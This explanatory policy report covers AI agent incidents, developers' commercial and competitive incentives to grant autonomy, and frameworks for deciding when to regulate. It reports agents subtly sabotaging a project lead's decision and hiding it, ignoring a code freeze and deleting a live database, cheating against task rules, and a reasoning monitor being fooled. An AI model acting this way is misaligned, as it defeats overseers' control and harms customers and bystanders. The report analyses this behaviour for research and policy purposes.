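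Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage is an even clearer failure of disposition. The agent had read the project lead's decision and wrote that it should "intervene subtly", so more information about the limit would not have helped. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs of that scenario and hid what it had done in 11 of them. These rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen at a real company, because Lynch and colleagues found the scenario by searching for failures, partly by adjusting it against this same model. The model also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test.

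In a less dramatic example, Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with rules against copying the original program or using the internet. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, when the rules were still in memory, so losing the rules can't explain why they started.

The Replit case is hard to classify. Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze, and the agent later admitted to ignoring it, which suggests the problem was its disposition. But an agent can write a convincing confession just by reading the record of what it did. The public accounts don't establish whether the freeze was still in the agent's working memory when it ran the command. Only rerunning the agent with the instruction restored could have settled the question.

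The two kinds of failure also overlap, since agents differ in how much evidence of a limit they need before they stop. Ying and colleagues gave two models the same summary of a content-moderation task, which left out a ban on suspending accounts. DeepSeek suspended five accounts. Hy4-preview first asked the policy lead for approval, although nothing in the summary required it. A cautious model can make up for missing information, but a reckless one, like Mythos 5, may ignore a limit unless it is almost certain that the limit applies. How small a change can make an agent harmful therefore depends partly on the model.

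### Which remedies fit which failure?

Failures of information have simple remedies. Developers can store limits separately from the conversation so that summaries can't drop them. Wang and colleagues built a program that picks out a user's limits and adds them back after each compaction, which preserved over 90% of them. Chen found that rules in an ordinary user message weakened after compaction, but the same rules did not weaken at all when they were in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many harnesses leave untouched.

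Long-term memory needs similar care, because a stored note can lose a condition. "The customer may have a refund if a manager agrees" could become "the customer may have a refund". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which this kind of loss occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. The resulting unauthorised actions stopped when each memory was stored with a label recording how much authority its source had.

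Restraining an agent that disregards what it remembers requires changing the model, usually through training, rather than improving its memory. Chen's results suggest that good training can have lasting effects. Compaction raised violations of rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not destroying a live database, rose by only 6 points, presumably because models have learned to avoid such actions regardless of their instructions. But general training can't inform a model that one company has frozen its code this week, so developers need both better memory and better training.

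It is also harder to check whether training has worked. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that more training on good conduct reduced the biased reasoning behind such actions. The later models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how far the improvement extends to real systems.

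Monitoring can catch either kind of failure, but a bad disposition can undermine it. Anthropic's newest live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Another monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had concluded that the environment was a simulation, and its reasoning persuaded the monitor too.

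Removing an agent's opportunity to do harm works whatever the cause of the harm, as long as the barrier holds. An agent that can't reach a live database can't delete it, whether it has forgotten the code freeze or is ignoring it. Letting only a person press the delete button also protects a mailbox, and backups limit the damage when a barrier fails. But these measures make an agent less useful. An agent with no access to the live database can't repair it during the night, and a company whose competitors offer that service has a reason to restore the access.

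## Why do developers keep giving AI systems more autonomy?

Developers can sell more if their agents need less supervision. Unsupervised agents also speed up the developers' own research, and a company that limits its agents' autonomy may fall behind one that doesn't. Developers also have reasons to be cautious, because customers want reliable agents and a public failure is expensive.

### Less supervision makes an agent cheaper to use

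Suppose a job takes a programmer ten hours at $50 an hour, and an agent can do it with $40 of computing. If the agent needs four hours of the programmer's supervision, the job costs $240 instead of $500. With an agent that needs only half an hour of checking, it costs $65, so a customer could pay up to $175 more for that agent, even though both produce the same work. As computing gets cheaper, supervision makes up more of the cost, so reducing it becomes the main way for developers to offer better value.

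Businesses already spend heavily on agents that write software. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies take 70% of this market. In February, Anthropic (2026) put the run-rate revenue of Claude Code (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over $2.5 billion. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) gives over $14 billion for June and, citing the tracking firm TickerTrends, $15.1 billion for 10 August. The August figure is an outside estimate, but measurement error is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise in six months. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI’s most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run-rate revenue across all products rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August.

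Revenue is only indirect evidence that customers want autonomy, since a programmer who approves every command also pays for Claude Code. The savings have also disappointed many buyers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Agents could be saving less labour than their makers promise. But a developer could instead conclude that savings are small because staff still spend so much time supervising, and respond by building agents that need less supervision.

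### Approvals take time

An agent that asks for permission has to wait for a reply. As a hypothetical example, if a busy user takes seven minutes to respond, an agent that asks after every three minutes of work is idle 70% of the time, while one that asks after every 30 minutes is idle 19% of the time. If the user is asleep, the first request stops the agent until morning. These delays give people who run several agents at once a reason to switch approvals off. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, experienced users approved everything automatically about twice as often as new users.

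Checking the work afterwards has a similar limit. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load on each human reviewer doubled as programmers adopted AI. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in October that autonomous work could outpace the people who review it. Such a company can slow its agents down, hire more reviewers or let AI do more of the reviewing. Only the last option is cheap, so human oversight may shrink even if everyone at the company thinks it is important.

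### Agents speed up the developer's own research

AI companies are the most demanding users of their own systems because they want to automate AI research. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was aiming for an automated research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI says it reached the first goal on time. Anthropic's plans are less precise. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus the company published before selling shares, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

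Even a modest gain in speed could decide which company leads. Suppose two companies are level, and one lets agents run experiments overnight without approval, which makes its research 20% faster. After a year, that company is 2.4 months ahead. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this could be enough to overtake a rival. If the better models then speed up the next round of research, the lead grows.

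Some of the risk falls on the developer. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that misaligned models doing its research could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". That gives the company a strong reason to monitor its own agents. But no outside customer can complain or cancel a contract if Anthropic monitors these agents too little, and flaws in a future model might not appear for months.

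### Rivals and other countries

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support developing tools for slowing automated AI research. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had already opposed the idea. If the leaders who backed a slower pace meant what they said, their companies are moving faster than they would choose to if their rivals also slowed down.

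Part of this pressure is commercial. TickerTrends estimates reported in DoNews show Claude Code growing by 5.2% and OpenAI's Codex by 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's business with companies doubled in the third quarter. Anthropic's overall growth slowed in the same quarter. A developer can lose its lead within months if its product becomes more annoying to use than a competitor's.

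Anthropic also has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year, a third more than its current revenue. Some of the agreements require payment even if demand falls, and customers can cut their use quickly. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, so it isn't desperate. But its plans only work if customers hand over much more work to its AI than they do now.

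Rivalry between countries is another motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

People who worry about AI can also find reasons to stay in the race to build it. In a reader's example from *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a company sees an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and only a 60% chance if somebody else does, so stopping alone is a bad bet. The arithmetic is right, but every company can believe it is the careful one, and most of them must be wrong. If they all speed up for this reason, the chance of a good outcome may fall below 80% for everyone.

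### A toy model of who pays for the harm

When a developer decides how much autonomy to allow, it may not pay for all the harm that follows. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than those who decide and profit an externality. A toy model, with invented numbers, illustrates how much this can matter. Let $a$ be the level of autonomy, and suppose it brings a benefit of $10a$ and does harm of $a^2$, so that each extra step does more damage than the last. If the firm receives all the benefit and bears a share $s$ of the harm, it chooses $a$ to maximise

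$$10a - s a^2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad a = \frac{5}{s}$$

Society's net gain is $10a - a^2$, whoever bears the harm.

| Share of the harm the firm bears | Autonomy it chooses | Firm's gain | Other people's loss | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 75% | 6.7 | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 25% | 20 | 100 | 300 | −200 |

In the model, a firm that bears all the harm chooses a level of autonomy of 5, which is also best for society. A firm that bears half the harm chooses 10, and other people lose as much as it gains. It can do this without being reckless or misjudging the risk. When a firm bears almost all the harm, its choice does little damage to society, but the damage grows quickly as its share falls.

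The model leaves out benefits to other people, which matter a great deal. If the firm received only half the benefit and bore half the harm, it would choose 5 again. This is roughly the situation with an agent that does a customer's accounts, because the customer gets much of the benefit and suffers from many of the mistakes, and the two sides can settle the rest in a contract. Bystanders are in a different situation. Hugging Face and the maintainer whose project Mythos 5 attacked in July had no part in the tests that harmed them.

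A developer probably bears a smaller part of the loss from the largest harms than from lesser ones. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, and according to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

Company disclosures loosely fit this pattern. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, for which a company can easily be sued, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Almost none of the 200 acknowledged the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. But a company can manage a risk without publishing anything about it. The researchers also collected most of the documents before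 the summer's incidents, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed at the time.

### An experiment with a two-player race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave under this sort of pressure. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people.

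In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the players split them if they tied.

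The danger in playing Unsafe was a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned. It could strike only players who won or tied, and its probability was

$$q = p_{\max} \times \frac{\text{number of Unsafe choices}}{\text{number of rounds}}$$

The researchers set $p_{\max}$ at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. The table shows a player's calculated average earnings over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, assuming that one player's setback leaves the other's prize unchanged.

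| How the two play | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do far better if they both stay safe than if they both race. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a safe rival wins the whole prize at little risk, even in the harshest version of the game.

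Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. One reason the first failed may be that, as the table shows, the temptation to make one Unsafe move is almost as strong at 90% as at 60%. Players did choose Unsafe somewhat more often in a 10% version that the researchers added later.

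The researchers found the clearest pattern only when they explored the data afterwards. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if their rival had just chosen it, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. The type of regression they had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, showed a much smaller effect that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

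The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, as the paper's title claims, is weaker still. Falling behind made Unsafe play more likely mainly after a round in which both players had been safe, and this result was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated chance of choosing it again was slightly higher for those further ahead. The finding that people copy an unsafe rival would summarize the paper better.

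It is uncertain how much of this applies to companies. The players risked small sums in a short game, while an AI company has lawyers, faces regulators and must protect its reputation. Every pair was in a race, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The winner also took everything, whereas Claude Code and Codex have both grown. On the other hand, Unsafe choices put only the player's own earnings at risk. A company's risks can also harm outsiders, which should make the temptation to take them stronger. The experiment offers modest support for what the companies' employees wrote in July, that it is hard to hold back when a rival doesn't.

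### What pushes companies towards caution

Customers do not want agents that delete their databases. When Replit's agent deleted one, the company had a strong commercial reason to add safeguards, because the affected customer had a large audience. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* treats rogue agents as an operational risk that grows as they get more autonomy and access, and expects failures to lead to legal liability and tighter regulation.

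Customers can also allow an agent more autonomy because it is reliable. A bank will let an agent do more if it trusts it, so a developer that wants to sell to banks has to make its agents safer first. In such markets, commercial pressure increases both safety and autonomy. This works best for failures that customers see often enough to affect what they buy, and badly for rare disasters, because a careless product can have the same record as a careful one for years.

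Anthropic's investors are in a weak position to punish the company for caution. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and the responsible development of AI. A company owned by its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports from Reuters that the shares rose by about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced new limits on 30 November. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors saw the limits as a serious cost.

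### How far have companies held back?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Giving up a finished product in the middle of a race showed restraint, but it was also good business, since few companies would want an agent with those faults. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap in its schedule was short.

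Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Working around rules contributed to many of the summer's breaches. But Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and a revised version will not guide development until 2027.

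Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he uses the group's forecasting model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

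A six-week pause in training can delay progress by only a few days because researchers and their agents keep looking for better methods, and the delayed model will benefit from whatever they find. The estimate depends on a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland wants a much longer pause than Amodei does. The delay could still be worth more than two or three days if Anthropic uses it to fix a serious weakness. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether the pause set Anthropic back at all, since a company that has just finished a large training run might have spent those weeks refining the result anyway.

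Amodei's other step targets research by AI more directly. Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a rapid takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks at most.

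### Which way does the balance point?

Developers' incentives favour more autonomy overall, but much more strongly in some cases than in others. These incentives do least harm where the customer suffers most of the damage from a mistake and can easily see who caused it, because a developer that loosens control too early then loses sales. Developers have less incentive to be careful where agents can harm people other than the customer, and even less where the harm is so large that the company could never pay for it.

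AI autonomy may be most worrying in a developer's own research. Less supervision brings an immediate advantage over rivals, outsiders can't easily see what the company has given up to get it, and part of any harm would fall on people who never used the product. Anthropic has imposed its 14-day limit in this area, which suggests that its leaders recognise the problem.

The companies' acts of restraint are delays of a few weeks and a draft of better rules, and none of them takes a permission away from an agent already on sale. This is about as much as a company can do on its own when its competitors are only a few months behind. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow frontier development by itself, and its voluntary steps since then have been small enough to fit that reading.

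## How should uncertainty and developers' incentives affect the decision to act?

When AI autonomy becomes dangerous depends partly on how fast companies train new models and how much they let agents do, both of which governments can restrict. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of dangerous autonomy can affect the outcome, because companies and governments may change their decisions in response. Forecasters who ignore these decisions leave out much of what will determine the date.

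Some forecasters state this condition explicitly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that 2027 will probably bring an AI that a company would rather have than the world's best team of human researchers, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If that condition is left out, the forecast sounds like a reason to give up on changing the outcome, although Lifland himself wants a pause.

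Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. He thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. People can clearly make the risk larger or smaller, but it doesn't follow that they can make it very small.

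A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a warning about 2027 persuades companies to slow down and nothing bad happens, the warning will look like a false alarm. It may instead bring the predicted date forward by convincing each company that a rival is about to win.

### When permission matters more than ability

Many of the possible harms require an organisation to give an agent access to something important. Suppose agents become able to do such a job in $A$ years, and people let them do it unsupervised in $B$ years. The danger then begins after

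$$T = \max(A, B)$$

Suppose agents could run a power grid in one year, but grid operators plan a five-year trial before letting them run it unsupervised. The danger would begin in five years. If the operators shortened the trial to two years because a competitor was saving money, the danger would begin three years sooner, even if AI stopped improving after the first year. A law requiring human approval for eight years would instead delay the danger by three years. But if agents needed ten years to become capable enough, neither the shorter trial nor the law would change the date.

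Commercial pressure to reduce supervision lowers $B$. According to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and adoption is outpacing the ability to protect against the risks. If so, permission may not hold the danger back for long.

The formula doesn't apply to agents that take access they weren't given. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents permission to attack Hugging Face, so a rule about permissions would have helped only if it had made OpenAI build better barriers or monitor the test.

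### A rule for deciding when to prepare

People can often agree to prepare without agreeing on a date. Preparing now is worthwhile when

$$p \times r \times D > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that, if people wait, the danger arrives before they could finish preparing. $D$ is the loss it would cause, $r$ is the share of that loss that preparing now would prevent, and $C$ is the cost of preparing. Dividing both sides by $rD$ gives the lowest probability that justifies acting:

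$$p > \frac{C}{rD}$$

If the loss is 100 and preparation would prevent half of it, a measure that costs 2 is worthwhile for anyone who puts $p$ above 4%. The table applies the rule to more expensive measures and to three people with different views.

| Cost of the measure | Threshold for $p$ | Someone who says 5% | Someone who says 20% | Someone who says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |
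| 8 | 16% | Wait | Prepare | Prepare |
| 20 | 40% | Wait | Wait | Prepare |
| 60 | None | Wait | Wait | Wait |

Disagreements about timing therefore matter a lot for costly measures and very little for cheap ones. A measure that costs 60 is never worthwhile here, because it can prevent a loss of at most 50.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. With the numbers above, a 5% chance would justify only the cheapest measure. It would justify much more in the paper's worst case, because the loss would be far larger relative to the cost.

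They also propose a measure that would take little effort, a scale of warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental failure of control), so that governments and companies can agree on their responses in advance. This summer's incidents would have been hard to place on it. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, and the next levels mostly cover incidents in ordinary use. The attacks came from tests but hit real organisations, and some involved concealment, which the scale associates with level 4. Settling such questions before the next incident would also take little effort.

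The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also asked for the tools for a slowdown, not the slowdown itself. Building these tools is much less burdensome than using them, so someone could support building them at a $p$ of 5% and support a slowdown only at 40%.

Slow measures need an early start, but even then they can come too late to help. Short timelines are therefore a reason to prefer fast measures, but not to support every measure. Suppose an expert thinks the danger is equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten years, and a measure takes two years to set up. If the government waits three years before starting, the measure will be ready after five years, so $p$ is 50%. In two-fifths of those cases, the danger arrives within two years, too soon for even an immediate start to help. If the measure prevents half the loss once it is working, $r$ is 30%, and starting now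 is worth up to 15. For somebody certain that the danger will arrive within a year, $r$ is zero and the measure is worth nothing.

### Unknown losses and rules that misfire

Nobody knows how large $D$ is. If it could be anything from 10 to 1,000, the threshold for a measure that costs 2 ranges from 40% down to 0.4%. Using a loss that most people on both sides would consider possible can reduce this problem. Amodei thinks a botnet run by AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage is $100 billion and a measure would prevent a tenth of it, spending $100 million is worthwhile at a $p$ above 1%, and spending $1 billion at a $p$ above 10%. The case for modest measures therefore doesn't depend on a risk of human extinction. A long pause in AI development would cost far more, so its supporters need a much larger loss to justify it.

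Very large losses cause a different problem, because they can justify almost anything. If $D$ is a billion, a measure that costs 20 is worthwhile at a probability of four in 100 million, which nobody could distinguish from zero. The same reasoning could justify the opposite policy, since a pause might also have a tiny chance of leading to a permanent dictatorship. It seems sensible to use the rule only for probabilities that we can distinguish from zero using evidence. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave an average probability of about 17% for a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2030, which passes that test despite the survey's weaknesses. The forecasting panel's estimate of a 0.08% chance that a tenth of humanity will die by 2030, if progress is slow, may not pass it.

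Early rules can also do harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 would have risked creating pointless paperwork while missing the most important dangers.

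If $M$ is the expected harm from a badly aimed rule, the condition becomes

$$p \times r \times D > C + M$$

With a cost of 2 and an expected harm of 3, the threshold rises from 4% to 10%. This favours measures that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, such as requiring companies to report incidents. Anthropic supported such laws first, partly because the reports would help legislators design better rules later. Amodei now wants binding tests like those for aircraft. But he also worries that governments' current steps are at least a year behind the technology, which is a consequence of waiting for the risks to become clear.

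### Warnings and reassurances from people who profit

Many of the most vocal people on both sides have money at stake. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers use. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang sees a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 and suspects the motives of AI leaders who warn of disaster. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Huang suggested their alarm about cyberattacks is also a sales pitch.

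Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that only weeks before giving his 0% estimate, Huang had said AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a company could lose control of its agents without ending the world. Huang's 0% is for AI ending the world and doesn't cover lesser disasters, such as a damaging botnet. He also told CBS in September that concerns about safety were legitimate.

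At the other extreme, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

One way to decide how much weight to give such statements is to ask how likely the speaker would be to make them if they were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is near. In these invented examples, the listener then hears one of three people:

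| Speaker | Chance of saying this if the danger is near | Chance if it isn't | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher who warns | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Company leader who gains from warning | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Supplier who reassures | 90% | 99% | 9% |

The supplier's reassurance hardly changes the estimate, because the supplier would probably have offered it anyway. The company leader's warning changes it a little more, but much less than the independent researcher's does.

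Amodei's proposals have faced the most detailed criticism of this kind. In September he proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, that companies and governments in democracies jointly limit the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that all of the proposals would benefit the company and that Amodei could revise any that got in its way.

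Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what colleagues at Anthropic earn will eventually apply for a job there, while one who earns the same may depend on Anthropic's funders. Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

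The standard reply, that an argument stands apart from its author's motives, is right, but it doesn't cover testimony. If Amodei argues that agents have attacked strangers' computers and are becoming more capable, anyone can check both claims, whatever he stands to gain. Karpf's point about pay is also an argument, and it would be just as good if he had a grudge against Anthropic. But when Anthropic describes how fast its unreleased models are improving, outsiders have to take much of it on trust, so the company's motives matter.

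Readers can also compare what a company says with the laws it asks for. Huang claims that AI leaders want to be "relieved of the laws we do have". In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

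*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Requiring the risk to be imminent also loses much of the benefit of preparing early. By the end of November, Amodei wanted states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and wrote that complying with AI rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. The draft partly supports Huang and Karpf, but Amodei's later essay is hard to explain as an attempt to escape existing law.

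### How much time would pacing buy?

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given place build AI above a certain level of capability. The extra time is valuable only if someone can use it. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of agents. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

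His most specific proposal is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve future ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In that forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

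Lifland gets similar results. He estimates that a 60 to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to five months. He uses the same forecasting model, so this isn't independent confirmation. In Gould and Bostock's results, each extra day of waiting adds roughly two days of delay. If that ratio held for longer waits, a full year of delay would require a wait of about six months for each new model. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially and block models whose safety has not kept up with their capability, so his proposals together could cause more delay than these estimates suggest.

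Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so he wants a pause followed by an international agreement. He and his colleagues point out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat, because there would be less advanced technology to copy or steal. This weakens, but doesn't remove, the objection that pacing would hand the lead to China.

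### What other responses assume about timing

Pacing is only one of several responses, and each depends on different assumptions about when the danger will arrive.

| Response | Assumption about timing | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing with embedded evaluators | Danger is near, and a year or two would help a lot | A short delay achieves little if safety takes a decade |
| Societal resilience | Society has time to build defences | A fast attack arrives before the defences |
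| No fully autonomous agents | None; the ban applies whatever the date | People give up benefits for years if the danger is distant |
| Non-agentic AI | Researchers can build it before dangerous agents are common | Companies already depend on agents when it is ready |
| Liability | Small harms come first, so developers can learn from lawsuits | The first serious harm is too large for anyone to pay |
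| New laws | Congress and a regulator can act in time | The rules take effect after the danger has arrived |

Kapoor and colleagues want resilience to become central because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Society would then need defences that work even when somebody else's model is badly trained or misused. These might include faster software repairs, tested backups and staff who can run a hospital without AI. Such defences would be useful in 2027 or 2040, so this approach depends less on a forecast than pacing does. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But many defences take years to build, and if AI is already spreading through critical infrastructure faster than protection against it, institutions may not be cautious enough to allow that time.

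A ban on fully autonomous agents, which Mitchell and colleagues support, would avoid the timing problem because it wouldn't depend on evidence of danger. But one company's refusal to build such agents would have little effect if its competitors kept building them.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, proposes building a powerful "Scientist AI" that, unlike an agent, would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would propose explanations for what it observed and estimate how likely each was to be true, and the other would use those explanations to answer questions. Scientists could use the system for research, and developers could use it to check other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and the software around the agent would block the action if that chance was above a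 set limit.

The UK AI Security Institute's replay gives this idea some support. Mythos 5 carried on with the attack, but it usually identified the harm when researchers asked about it directly. A separate system that only answered questions might have given the same answer and stopped the attack.

People can easily turn a question-answering system into an agent, which weakens the proposal. They only have to ask which action would best achieve a goal, let a program carry out the answer, and repeat. A company under commercial pressure would be tempted to do this. Using such a system to check agents is therefore more realistic than using it to replace them. It also takes much less time, because companies could keep the agents they already sell.

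Liability addresses developers' incentives most directly, since it makes them pay for harm to other people. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes draft legislation from a House Democrat that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Amodei wants developers to pay when they fail to take reasonable care. Victims would then have to show that the developer was careless, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence. Mowshowitz calls liability vital but thinks it isn't enough by itself. Its limits are clearest for the largest losses, which no company could pay.

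### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills to regulate frontier AI, none of which has passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

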